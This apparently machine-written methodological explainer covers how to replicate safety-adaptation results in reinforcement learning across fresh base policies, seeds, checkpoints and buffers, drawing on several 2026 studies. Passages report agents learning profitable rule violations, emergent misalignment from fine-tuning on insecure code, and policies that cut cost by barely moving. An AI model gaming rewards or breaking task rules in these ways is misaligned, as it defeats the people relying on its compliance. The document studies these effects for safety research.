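# Reproducing safety-adaptation results across independently trained base policies in reinforcement learning

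## What a safety-adaptation result is and what it depends on

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment one step at a time, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that turns the current situation into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes the state as input (for a robot, perhaps its speed, its joint angles and the distance to nearby objects) and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode.

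Ordinary training optimizes only what the reward measures. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a simulated agent trained on reward alone cut straight through the hazard zones between its goals and reached 33 goals in one episode. An agent trained under a limit on hazard contact drove around most of the zones and still reached 31.

The usual formal statement of such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds a cost function and a budget d. Cost is a second number at every step, and it records unsafe events: 1 for each step above a speed limit, for example,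 or an amount that grows with how far the agent has strayed into a hazard. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The constraint applies to an average, so a policy with a mean cost of 22 meets a budget of 25 even if an occasional episode costs 100. The textbook quantity also differs a little from the one people measure. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint using discounted costs and require the bound to hold from every starting state. In their experiments, they average the undiscounted cost of the final policy over 128 episodes and call the policy safe if that average is below 25.

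### Adapting a trained policy

A developer can build the cost limit into training from the start, but often a trained policy already exists, and starting again takes many environment steps (500 million per training run in CRAX). Adaptation is also useful for physical robots, because policies trained in a simulator usually lose some performance on the real machine, and hours of practice on the machine can break it. Tasks also change after deployment, and further training on the new task can erase safe behaviour on the old one.

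A safety adaptation changes a trained policy, or adds a part to it, to reduce harmful behaviour while keeping task performance. The policy after ordinary training is called the base policy, and the policy after the change is called the adapted policy. A safety-adaptation result is a claim that the adapted policy has a lower cost than the base policy and keeps most of its return. Two methods show how different these changes can be.

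SafeAdapt is for a policy that is safe on one task and must now learn another. It starts from a labelling rule that marks unsafe actions (in Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes in the ice, any move into a hole). For every state in which some action is unsafe, the method lists the actions that are safe. It then computes a box around the policy's parameters. Each parameter may move up or down by its own amount α, and the method makes the box as large as it can while a verification procedure still certifies every policy inside it as safe in the listed states. Only then does training on the new task begin. After each update the algorithm clips any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge:

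θ_new = clip(θ + update, θ_base − α, θ_base + α).

The certificate uses a threshold on the total probability of safe actions. If a state has m safe actions and the policy gives them a total probability of more than m/(m+1), the likeliest safe action has a probability above 1/(m+1). All the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the likeliest action overall is safe. SafeAdapt applies the threshold with the largest m found in any listed state. The guarantee covers only agents that always take the likeliest action, in worlds with finitely many states and actions. The base policy must also pass the same test before adaptation; otherwise, there is no box and the algorithm stops.

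The SafeAdapt experiments used ten seeds, the numbers that initialise a random generator. On a 4×4 Frozen Lake, plain fine-tuning on the new task left the policy safe in 88% of the listed states of the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy that penalises changes to parameters that mattered earlier, left it safe in 94%, and SafeAdapt in 100%. All three methods learned the new task perfectly. In Poisoned Apple, where the agent must collect good apples and leave the poisoned ones, the figures were 93%, 93% and 100%, respectively. The theorem does not guarantee performance, and SafeAdapt's mean reward on the old Frozen Lake task fell short of perfect, at 0.90, where 1 means that the agent reached the goal. Strictly, SafeAdapt preserves safety that the base policy already has. An earlier step fine-tunes the policy until it is safe in every listed state, and that step fits the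 definition of safety adaptation more closely.

*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) adapts a locomotion policy trained in simulation for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. It freezes each of the base policy's weight matrices W₀ and adds a low-rank adapter beside it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x, the layer's output before its activation function changes from W₀x to W₀x + BAx, up to a scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the adapted policy initially behaves exactly like the base policy. Training adjusts only A and B, in both the network that chooses actions and the network that estimates future return. The product BA has rank 1, so each layer can change along only one direction, and the number of trainable parameters falls by about 99%. When a separate filter monitoring the robot's state predicts a violation, such as too much tilt, a recovery controller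 takes over and returns the robot to a stable stand.

Over four seeds, full fine-tuning without the filter produced an average of 14.25 falls or crashes while the robot learned to trot and 69 while it learned to jump. Adding the filter and the recovery controller reduced these averages to 7.5 and 17.5, and SLowRL reduced them to 0 and 2. For jumping, most of the improvement came from the filter and the controller. The adapter accounts for the rest, although the two approaches also used different learning rates, each tuned separately. Daneshmand and colleagues report a zero-failure rate across all seeds, but in their table this is true only of trotting. Their headline 46.5% reduction in fine-tuning time is the simple average of 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping. The failure counts cover only the adaptation period, so they don't measure how safe the finished policy is.

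### Whether a new seed meant a new base policy

SLowRL averages its results over four random seeds, but these are probably four adaptations of the same base policy, so they don't show whether the results hold for other base policies. Daneshmand and colleagues "assume" a base policy from the simulator, freeze it, and don't state that they retrained it for any seed. They also describe the base policy in the failure test as intentionally fragile and highly sensitive to aggressive updates. A sturdier one might have fallen less often under full fine-tuning, which would have reduced the adapter's advantage.

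SafeAdapt, by contrast, seems to have used ten separate base policies, though it does not state this explicitly. It reports that each experiment run trains its policies, and its settings cover training the source policy as well as adapting it. The scores cannot confirm that the base policies were different. Every Frozen Lake base policy had to earn full reward on the old task and reach a safety rate of 100% before adaptation, so even ten different networks would have identical scores.

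On the 8×8 lake, SafeAdapt's mean reward is 0.88 on both tasks, supposedly over ten seeds. If each run scores 0 or 1, ten runs cannot average 0.88, but seven successes in eight runs would average 0.875, which rounds to 0.88. Perhaps two runs dropped out because their base policies failed the entry check. If so, anyone testing the method on other base policies would want to know about those two networks.

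### The chain of random draws

In an invented example, a simulated wheeled robot drives to targets across a floor with hazard zones. Each step inside a zone adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the budget is 25 per episode. A team trains one base policy, which earns a good return at a mean cost of 60 per episode. The team runs this policy and stores the transitions (state, action, reward, cost, next state) in a buffer, then adapts the policy from that buffer and evaluates it again. The adapted policy has a mean cost of 22 per episode and keeps 92% of the original return.

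The team would like to claim that its adaptation works on robots trained by this recipe, but so far it has worked on one network. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of the language model BERT, describes the same gap between a single model "artifact" and the training "procedure" that created it. Sharing one saved model makes research cheap and comparisons easy, but then nobody can separate the effect of the design from the peculiarities of that model.

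Chance enters the robot's result at five points, and each stage inherits what the stage before it produced.

Base training starts from random network parameters, and random actions and events in the environment then give each agent its own stream of experience. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the initial parameters to nature and the experience to nurture. The resulting variation between runs is large. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that it is greater than in ordinary supervised learning and adds that empirical studies often overlook it.

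*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found that a run's starting point explained little of the variation in scores, which suggests that fixing the starting point alone would not remove most of it. The researchers took ten combinations of initial network and first experience, started two runs from each that shared nothing else, and measured how well one run's score predicted the other's. The correlation was very small. On some tasks, a few runs that never learned at all accounted for most of the variance. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) controlled the sources of randomness separately. Leaving initialisation uncontrolled was enough to produce large variance, and controlling every source removed the variance completely. The two findings are compatible if training amplifies small differences from any source.

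**Choice of checkpoint.** A training run saves many checkpoints of the policy's parameters, and the team picks one as the base policy. If they pick the highest-scoring one, part of that score is luck. Two checkpoints with the same return can also have quite different safety costs, because ordinary training ignores cost.

**Buffer collection.** The team fills the buffer by recording episodes run with the base policy, so the data depends on that policy's behavior and on chance differences between episodes. A robot that often grazes the edges of hazard zones produces many low-cost examples, while one that seldom enters a zone but then crosses the middle of it produces a few high-cost examples. A new base policy therefore produces a different buffer, even if the team keeps the same seed for data collection.

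During adaptation, the algorithm draws random batches from the buffer, and any new parameters may start from random values, as the matrix A does in SLowRL.

**Evaluation.** A trained policy scores differently from one episode to the next. *Let's Play Again* (2019) examined this variability in individual trained agents on Atari games. Researchers already trained several agents to account for luck in training, but to its authors' knowledge, the paper was the first to explore how much a single trained agent varies. If the wheeled robot's single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the mean over 100 episodes has a standard error of 30/√100 = 3, which equals the gap between 22 and the budget.

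The published experiments cover this chain unevenly:

| Stage | SafeAdapt, ten seeds | SLowRL, four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | Probably new for each seed | Probably one frozen policy |
| Checkpoint | In Frozen Lake, the first to reach the goal in a one-episode test, then safety fine-tuning | The policy after convergence in the simulator |
| Buffer | No sampled safety data: a rule generates the full list of states | No stored buffer: learning uses fresh experience |
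| Adaptation | New for each seed | New for each seed |
| Outcome | Safety and reward of the finished policy | Mainly falls and learning speed during adaptation |

### Reproduction, replication and a changed recipe

Scientific fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" in different and sometimes contradictory ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) proposed definitions meant to work for all fields. Reproducibility means getting consistent computational results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies of the same question, each using its own data. Generalizability is the extent to which a result applies in other contexts or populations.

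For the wheeled robot, a reproduction reruns the team's code with the original seeds and buffer, and should give 22 again. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement in many such cases, although achieving it in deep reinforcement learning takes some care because graphics processors can add small random differences. A replication follows the same recipe but uses independently trained base policies. Each starts from a new initialisation, with new seeds and newly collected experience, and shares no parameters or data with the original. A study that changes the recipe, for example by using a larger network or a different training algorithm, tests generalizability.

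The line between rerunning an experiment and collecting new data is less clear in reinforcement learning than in fields where data come from a survey or a laboratory, because the code generates its own data. Changing one seed can turn a rerun into a new data collection. Using a new adaptation seed with the old base policy and the old buffer belongs to neither category, since it makes new random draws from existing data. A statement that a result "replicated over ten seeds" is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It is more informative to name the stages that were repeated with new random draws, since repeating each stage answers a different question.

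The robot team needs to know whether the result replicates on the next base policy trained by the same recipe. That policy might start at a mean cost of 90, and the same proportional reduction would then leave it at 33, which is over budget.

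## What each kind of repetition shows

Anyone repeating the wheeled-robot result can restart the chain at any stage. They can run the finished policy for another hundred episodes, or train a new policy from random parameters. An earlier restart takes more work because every later stage has to run again, but a success then supports a wider claim. Published experiments give some idea of how much results vary at each stage, although few study safety adaptation and some come from related fields.

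### New evaluation episodes

The repetition that needs the least compute reruns the same adapted policy with new evaluation seeds. The robot's mean cost of 22 had a standard error of 3, so another hundred episodes could easily give 26, which is over budget. More episodes make the estimate more precise, but it still applies to only one network.

New episodes also remove the luck that enters a score when a team has used the same episodes to choose between policies.

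Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RE-0*, ran this check on a language model that writes short programs to control a simulated robot arm. To improve the model, they have a stronger model attempt each task. When its program fails, the system rewinds the simulator to a point before the failure, tries a correction there, and keeps the correction only if repeated replays show a clear benefit. The researchers then fine-tune the smaller model on the programs that complete the task. They measure task success and not safety, but they repeated two stages of the chain on the same five tasks. The table gives successes in 50 episodes:

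| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned policy | Same policy, unused evaluation seeds | Retrained, second seed | Retrained, third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restacking cubes | 4 | 31 | 28 | 44 | 36 |
| Wiping a spill | 34 | 50 | 49 | 33 | 33 |
| Nut assembly | 2 | 44 | 45 | 40 | 43 |
| Two-arm lift | 2 | 38 | 42 | 33 | 35 |
| Opening a door | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues had also used the original 50 evaluation seeds to decide whether to train a policy further, so they tested the policies again on 50 seeds they had never used. No fine-tuned policy's score changed by more than four successes. The original scores were therefore accurate for those particular policies, including the perfect score on the spill.

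A new evaluation seed doesn't always produce a new situation. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars under a cost limit and found that their driving simulator, MetaDrive, maps every evaluation seed to one of the 10,000 training scenarios, so their results on new seeds describe driving in the training scenarios. In another of their simulators, Bullet Safety-Gym, the seed had no effect on the starting state, so they could not give two policies the same episodes. Anyone who relies on new evaluation seeds should first check how the simulator uses them.

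### Fresh task instances

A stricter test is to keep the policy fixed and run it on newly generated problems, such as floor plans the wheeled robot has never crossed. Success supports a claim about how this policy performs on a family of tasks.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning on simulated work tasks. Each task states its rules, and an agent can finish it without breaking them, but at least one violation earns more reward than anything the rules allow. One policy learned from the task reward alone. Another lost one point of reward whenever it broke a rule during a task. Both started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained only on repairing a piece of work and publishing valid evidence that it passed its checks. Shen then tested them on a different job, dividing resources over several periods without exceeding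 an authorised total.

The main measure counts attempts in which a violation earned more than the best rule-abiding run could have. On 24 original problems with two attempts each, the reward-only policy had 20 such violations in 48 attempts and the safety-trained policy had 12. Shen then tested both policies on a frozen panel of 32 new problems. Records for one problem were missing, leaving 62 attempts per policy. The reward-only policy had 28 such violations and the safety-trained policy had 17. The gap was 16.7 percentage points on the original problems and 17.7 on the new ones.

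That is a close match, but the new problems kept the cost and capacity templates of the originals and changed only the schedules of values. The published 95% interval for the original gap, from 4.2 to 31.3 points, also accounts only for variation from the choice of problems. Shen calculated it by resampling the 24 problems while holding both policies fixed, and each role in the comparison had only one policy.

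The comparison with the untrained starting model is less favourable. On the new panel, that model had 20 profitable violations in 62 attempts, only three more than the safety-trained policy. Both had 39 rule violations in total, profitable or not. The fresh problems therefore confirm that safety training produced fewer violations than reward-only training, but they give little evidence for the safety-adaptation claim that it reduced violations below the starting level.

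Two of Shen's other results were much smaller on larger panels, though still in the same direction. The tasks involve releasing finished work while the requirements for evidence and approval change. On eight problems, safe completions rose from 7 of 16 under reward-only training to 15 of 16 under safety training, a gain of 50 points. On 32 new problems, they rose from 34 of 64 to 57 of 64, a gain of 36 points. In a harder version, where permission to use an outside service also changes during the task, the gain fell from 31 points on eight problems to 11 points on 32. With only 16 attempts, each one counts for more than 6 points, so chance could explain part of the decline. The tasks also varied more widely on the larger panels, which may have made them harder.

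### New adaptation seeds

Restarting at adaptation means rerunning the adaptation algorithm with the same base policy and data. For the wheeled robot, this would show whether the first run was lucky.

The last two columns of the table for RE-0 show this repetition. Three of the five tasks showed a large gain with every training seed. The result on the door task was also reproduced, but the base model already succeeded 48 times in 50, so that task could hardly have shown a failure to reproduce. On the spill task, both retrained policies scored 33, one less than the base model.

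The spill result shows why new evaluation episodes cannot replace new training seeds. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 93% to 100% for the original spill policy, and its score of 49 on unused seeds lies inside that interval. The retrained policies succeeded in 66% of episodes. The interval described the tested policy well but could not indicate what another training run would produce. If Zhang and colleagues had used either of the other training seeds first, they would have seen no gain on this task.

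One of the three spill policies learned the task perfectly, and the other two gained nothing. Averaging would hide this difference. The mean of 38.7 successes looks like a modest improvement over 34, but no policy scored near 38.7.

Harmful results can replicate too. A second round of training on the two-arm lift, which used one verified correction plus older examples, lowered the score from 38 to 29. Zhang and colleagues had already rejected the resulting policy when they repeated the round with another seed and got 23. The repetition gave them reason to attribute the drop to the round of training rather than to an unlucky seed.

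All these runs started from the same base model and used identical training examples. They support the claim that the procedure works on four tasks with this base model and these data, subject to the reservation about the door. A different base model might have produced different results even on those four tasks.

### New checkpoints and new data

A team can also take a different checkpoint from the original base-training run. The race-car experiments of Tetteh and Fleming show how much results can depend on when in training they are measured. They trained some cars with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that penalizes cost and raises the penalty while the mean cost is over budget, and others with their own version, which adds a reward based on camera images. With a budget of 25, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 20.9 at the end of training but averaged 41.4 over the last ten rounds. The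 image-based version had a mean cost of 22.4 at the end and averaged 22.5 over the same ten rounds.

Over the last ten rounds, PPO-Lagrangian was far over budget, although at the final checkpoint both methods met the budget and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost. The choice of checkpoint can therefore change the conclusion, but PPO-Lagrangian's figures come from only two training runs, too few to reliably measure how large this effect usually is.

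Researchers can also repeat the adaptation with new data, by running the same base policy again and adapting it from the new buffer. Success shows that the adaptation works on the data this policy normally produces, and that the first result didn't depend on a few especially useful episodes in the first buffer.

In RE-0, the training set for restacking cubes had only three examples, so a fresh collection could replace the whole set. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same base model on eight successful demonstrations of restacking and got 3 successes in 50, slightly below the base. Training on three verified corrections gave 46 in 50. This comparison doesn't measure ordinary variation between two buffers, because the training sets came from different selection rules and each score comes from a single run. It does show that a handful of examples can determine the outcome. The retraining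 runs reused their original examples, so they didn't test this source of variation.

### New base training

The robot team needs to repeat the adaptation on independently trained base policies. If the cost falls and the return is preserved on those policies too, the team can make a claim about its recipe, but only for that training algorithm, network size and environment.

One of Shen's experiments comes close to the starting point for such a test. It takes a policy that has already learned profitable violations through reinforcement learning and continues training it, either with the safety penalty or, for comparison, on reward alone. On the resource-sharing task, the policy that continued on reward alone broke a rule in 43 of 48 attempts, against 31 of 48 with the penalty. On a task with a limited number of external requests, the figures were 44 and 34. Shen started both continuations from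 one parent policy, so a replication would train several parents and repeat the comparison on each.

Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments show how much safety measurements can vary between complete training runs. The cost limit applies from the first training step, so the experiments don't adapt a finished base policy. Their method adds a small reward when CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores the view as similar to descriptions of good driving. The main outcome is the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds 100, which is four times the budget.

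| Setting | Training runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | With image reward | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |
| Bullet, car with hazards | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 (−3.1 to +1.9) |

The method helped on Hard, where nine of ten matched training seeds had a lower catastrophe rate. It made no detectable difference on Medium or Bullet, and all three seeds on Easy got worse. The MetaDrive settings differ in both traffic density and map size, so the experiment cannot show which changed the effect. Tetteh and Fleming have not found the cause of the harm on Easy.

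The researchers repeated this configuration by accident. They trained a second set of cars to test a different calibration of the image reward, but the calibration never took effect in MetaDrive, so they had two independently trained sets of the same configuration. The catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. On Hard, the second set's rate was 27.6%, only 4 points below the PPO-Lagrangian figure.

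Four of the Hard training seeds appear in both sets, and the gap on these was larger, at 11.5 points. The individual results imply a catastrophe rate on these four seeds of 23.0% in the first set and 34.5% in the second, compared with 30.5% for PPO-Lagrangian. Judged on these seeds alone, the image reward looks beneficial in the first set and harmful in the second.

This doesn't invalidate the result on Hard. Four or five runs give a rough estimate, and the interval from ten runs per method still excludes zero. Tetteh and Fleming reasonably conclude that they can detect the direction of the effect but not its size. A replication with four new runs could easily have missed the effect. The number of base policies a test needs depends on this kind of variation, which must be estimated separately.

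Training runs with the same seed can also differ unless the software controls every source of randomness. In five pairs of identically configured race-car runs, the return differed by as much as 47%, and in four pairs one run had more than twice the cost of the other at some point in training.

#### Lower cost from doing less

On Hard, 28.6% of episodes with the image reward had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Two of the ten training runs produced most of these episodes. Part of the reduction in catastrophes may therefore come from two policies that learned to avoid collisions by barely moving.

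Average return on Hard improved from −653 to −468, but this provides little separate evidence that the cars were doing their task better. Across 36 MetaDrive runs, mean return and mean cost had a correlation of −0.995, so return seems to be mostly another measure of the same collisions.

The problem is plainer on the race track, where Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,000 evaluation episodes and no car completed even one of the seven stages. Across six groups of runs, average cost rose with distance travelled (correlation 0.98), so a lower cost on this track is very little evidence of safer driving. Repeating only the cost measurement on new base policies could reproduce this false success, so every repetition also needs a direct measure of the task, such as targets reached or distance covered.

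### Different base models

Using different base models tests whether a result generalizes. The models may differ in size, architecture and training data as well as random seed.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides an unusually broad example, although it concerns supervised fine-tuning of language models, not reinforcement learning, and an adaptation that makes models less safe. It covers emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025, most prominently for GPT-4o.

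Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, with two training seeds each. For each seed, they trained one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code. The secure copy is a control adaptation that shows how much fine-tuning on code changes a model's answers without the insecure examples. Each copy completed 240 prompts three times, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the difference between the two copies' average scores.

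Only two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect on both seeds. The differences were 3.06 and 4.42 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 1.02 and 1.21 points for Qwen3-235B. Three more models showed a significant effect on only one seed, and the remaining seven showed no significant effect on either.

The count of two depends partly on the significance threshold. Llama-3.1-70B had a difference of 0.99 on its first seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 on its second, which was. Qwen3-235B qualified with a difference of 1.02. All three models with a partial result had positive differences on both seeds, so more seeds might move some of them into the consistent group. Even so, the strong result in GPT-4o clearly didn't carry over to most of the other models.

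Model size seems to explain some of the disagreement. Both consistent cases had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect's correlation with size was 0.67 across the 12 models and GPT-4o. The choice of base models can therefore determine the conclusion of a replication. A team that repeated the original experiment only on small models might have concluded that the effect was false, even though it might have seemed nearly universal to a team with access only to the largest.

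The remedy, stopping fine-tuning early, also varied between seeds. The researchers saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and looked for the latest one before the effect appeared. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40 on both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 on one seed, when the model had learned 96.6% of the coding task, and step 12 on the other, when it had learned only 75.1%. Anyone who chose step 24 based on the first seed would have stopped 12 steps too late on the second.

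### Whether a guarantee makes replication unnecessary

Some methods come with a proof that the policy will respect a constraint. If the proof covers every possible network and its assumptions hold, the constraint doesn't need to be tested on new networks. But a safety-adaptation result also includes the claim that the policy still does its task, and testing on new networks can check that claim.

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, built such a method for a simulated drone that flies through a maze. The drone's network learned by imitating an expert controller, not by reinforcement learning. At each moment it proposes an acceleration u_net. From the map and the drone's position and speed, the system calculates an ellipse of accelerations that will keep the drone in free space until the next command.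 An acceleration u lies in the ellipse if

g(u) = (u − v)ᵀM(u − v) ≤ 1,

where v is the centre of the ellipse and the matrix M gives its shape. The safety layer starts at v and takes a fixed number of steps towards the proposal:

u_new = u − γ[(u − u_net) + 2m g(u)^(k−1) M(u − v)].

The term (u − u_net) moves the command towards what the network proposed. The last term pulls it back to the centre, with the weight m setting the strength of the pull and the exponent k determining how sharply it grows near the edge. The step size is γ. Findeisen and colleagues prove that every step stays inside the ellipse if γ is small enough and

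m ≥ max(0, √g(u_net) − 1) / (2λ),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M. This choice makes the inward pull at the edge strong enough to cancel the outward pull from the proposal. The layer can calculate m and γ for any proposal, so the proof needs no assumption about how good the network is. It holds for a trained network, a badly trained one and one with random parameters.

The flight results are consistent with the proof. Findeisen and colleagues tested the drone in six unseen mazes, with six starting positions in each and three training seeds, for a total of 108 flights per condition. No drone touched a wall with the layer active. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall, while flights with it avoided the walls but never reached the goal.

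After training, between 60 and 102 flights reached the goal, depending on the policy. Policies trained without the layer on 10,000 examples reached the goal 90 times when they flew unfiltered, also without touching a wall. Adding the layer to these policies reduced arrivals to 60 and prevented no collisions in these mazes. With policies trained on 20,000 examples, adding the layer raised arrivals from 90 to 102. The layer and its guarantee were the same for both groups, so whether it helped or hindered depended on the policies it was added to.

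For example, the layer stopped one drone at a bend in the maze. The drone's sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network kept outputting the same action, the layer kept reducing it to zero, and the drone stayed where it was, safe but never able to reach the goal. Policies trained with the layer in place output a slightly different sideways acceleration at that point, which left enough forward motion after filtering.

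The 108 flights probably provide less evidence than 108 independent trials would. Each network started from six positions in each maze, and every count of arrivals and collisions in these tests is a multiple of six. A network therefore seems to have usually succeeded from all six positions in a maze or failed from all six. If so, each condition has about 18 separate outcomes from three training seeds, and further starting positions would add little. Testing more networks and more mazes would be more useful.

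The guarantee also has conditions that a replication should check. It applies to the drone's nominal motion, which is the motion predicted by the model used in the calculation. When the researchers added gusts of wind, some drones left their safe region even though every command satisfied the constraint. When they fixed the layer's coefficients in advance, using a limit wide enough for any output the policy could produce, the commands became so cautious that every flight ran out of time.

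With SafeAdapt, whose certificate depends on an entry test, new base policies would also show how often the method can start.

### Which claim each repetition permits

Each row assumes that the repetition succeeds and that everything earlier in the chain stays the same. The movements in the last column are examples, not typical values.

| What the team repeats | Claim it may make | What remains untested | Movement in published experiments |
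|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation episodes | This adapted policy performs as reported in situations of the same kind | Other problems and all other policies | At most 4 successes in 50 for the policies of Zhang and colleagues |
| Task instances | This adapted policy performs similarly on new problems from the same family | Luck in adaptation and base training | A gap of 16.7 points became 17.7 in one test by Shen; a gain of 31 points became 11 in another |
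| Adaptation seed | The adaptation works repeatedly on this base policy with this buffer | Other buffers and base policies | From 50 successes to 33 on the spill task of Zhang and colleagues |
| Checkpoint | The result holds at other moments of this base-training run | Other base-training runs | Mean cost of 20.9 at the end and 41.4 over the last ten rounds in Tetteh and Fleming, for policies without a later adaptation |
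| Buffer | The adaptation works on data that this base policy normally produces | Other base policies | Not isolated in the experiments above |
| Base training, with all later stages | The recipe works on independently trained base policies of this kind | Other algorithms, network sizes and environments | 8.2 points between two sets of runs, and 11.5 on shared seeds, in Tetteh and Fleming, for training from scratch |
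| Base model or training recipe | The result extends to the kinds of model tested | Kinds of model outside the test | A consistent effect in 2 of 12 models in Schreiber and Goldstein, for supervised fine-tuning |
| Nothing, because a proof covers every policy | The constraint holds wherever the assumptions hold | Whether the assumptions hold, and whether the policy still does its task | No wall contact, but 0 to 102 arrivals in 108 flights, in Findeisen and colleagues |

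## Preparing fresh base policies and fresh buffers

The wheeled-robot team now has to produce new base policies and adapt each one. The order of the work matters because a team that picks its seeds, checkpoints or settings after seeing results can unintentionally make a failure look like a success.

1. Freeze the code, the software versions and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and network size) for both base training and adaptation. Write down the rule for choosing a checkpoint from each training run.
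2. Draw new seeds, with separate ones for base training, data collection, adaptation and evaluation, and fix the order in which to use them.
3. Train the new base policies from random parameters on newly collected experience. Keep every run, including the disappointing ones.
4. Apply the checkpoint rule to each run. Eligibility gates, also set in advance, then decide which base policies can give an informative test.
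5. Run each base policy to collect its own buffer, with the same number of episodes and the same amount of random exploration each time.
6. Adapt each base policy from its own buffer, and run the control adaptation from the same starting point.
7. Record a hash of every configuration, checkpoint and buffer as soon as the file exists. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code.

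### Freezing the recipe

Published recipes often leave out something needed for replication. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the software behind CAGE Challenge 4, a benchmark in which trained agents defend a simulated computer network against a scripted attacker. Scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. They ran the released checkpoint of one defender, KEEP, with four evaluation seeds and got a mean of −191.34, close to the published −193.68, but training another KEEP was harder.

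The KEEP repository doesn't record how long the released network trained or how its developers chose the checkpoint. The KEEP paper describes 1,000,000 training episodes, but the released trainer defaults to 500,000, and a comment in the code says improvement stops at around 50,000. The trainer also builds an action-choosing network with 459,783 parameters, while the one in the released checkpoint has 476,167, so running the released code unchanged trains a different network from the one that produced the published score.

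The training recipe also includes the code that connects a policy to its simulator. In CAGE 4, restoring a computer takes five steps, and KEEP's connecting code checks whether an agent has finished its current action and skips the agent if it hasn't. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without this check on four matched seeds. The networks trained without it were ahead on all four seeds after 100 updates, but behind on all four from 200 updates until the comparison ended at 400.

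Changes to a team's own code can cause the same trouble. In *RLiD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose actions from a menu, with an extra term in the training objective to stop a model from favouring one menu letter. After changing how this term worked, they trained three new models on an arithmetic puzzle. After 12,800 training episodes, the new models solved only 7% to 13% of the test problems, while the original run seems to have solved about 31% at that point. They had not kept the original code and had to reconstruct it. Without knowing about the change, they could easily have attributed the drop to the new seeds.

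### Checking that the seeds work

Entering a new seed doesn't guarantee an independent run. KEEP's trainer simulates 25 episodes at a time in separate worker processes, which choose the random actions, but it sets the seed only in the main process. Two runs with the same seed therefore diverge from their first updates, and neither is repeatable.

The trainer also gives all 25 environments the same seed and sends the workers fresh copies of the same starting environments at every update, so every training episode begins from the same network layout. Finally, the learner's memory has five slots, one per agent, when it should have 25, one per episode. The learner therefore uses only the first five episodes of each update and discards the other 20.

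Unseeded workers still produce different policies, but nobody can reproduce them. The repeated layout is a bigger threat to independence, because ten base policies trained with the same environment seed would all learn on one layout and could share habits that work only there. Because of the discarded episodes, each policy also learns from only a fifth of the experience expected from the episode count.

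Rice and colleagues repaired the seeding and the layouts, built the larger network, and generated only the five episodes that the learner reads. They then trained three networks for 2,000 updates, the point at which improvement ends according to a comment in the code. The mean scores were −190.0, −218.7 and −316.7, a spread of 126.7 points, whereas the 95% interval from repeatedly evaluating the released network was only 22.5 points wide. Two of the three networks were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how fast each one learned.

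Their choice of seeds shows why the order of use should be fixed early. They had trained four networks for 400 updates and had enough computing time to continue training three. Before reading the 400-update scores of three of the four, they decided to take the seeds in numerical order. The seed they left out had the worst score, so leaving it out would look suspicious without the rule.

Repairing a trainer technically changes the recipe. Rice and colleagues tested one of the repairs separately by letting the learner read all 25 episodes, in fewer but larger updates. For the same number of episodes read, this raised the final score from −316.7 to −254.5 on one seed and made no clear difference on another. A team that finds a fault like this should decide before the main runs whether to repair it, and report the decision.

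Repeating training with the same seed and comparing checkpoints would have exposed the unseeded workers. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) ran this test in *GzDRL*, using their reinforcement-learning interface for the robot simulator Gazebo to train a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with the same seed, each in a new process, had identical parameter hashes at every checkpoint. When they trained with five different seeds, no checkpoints matched, and the final return averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of 7.05%.

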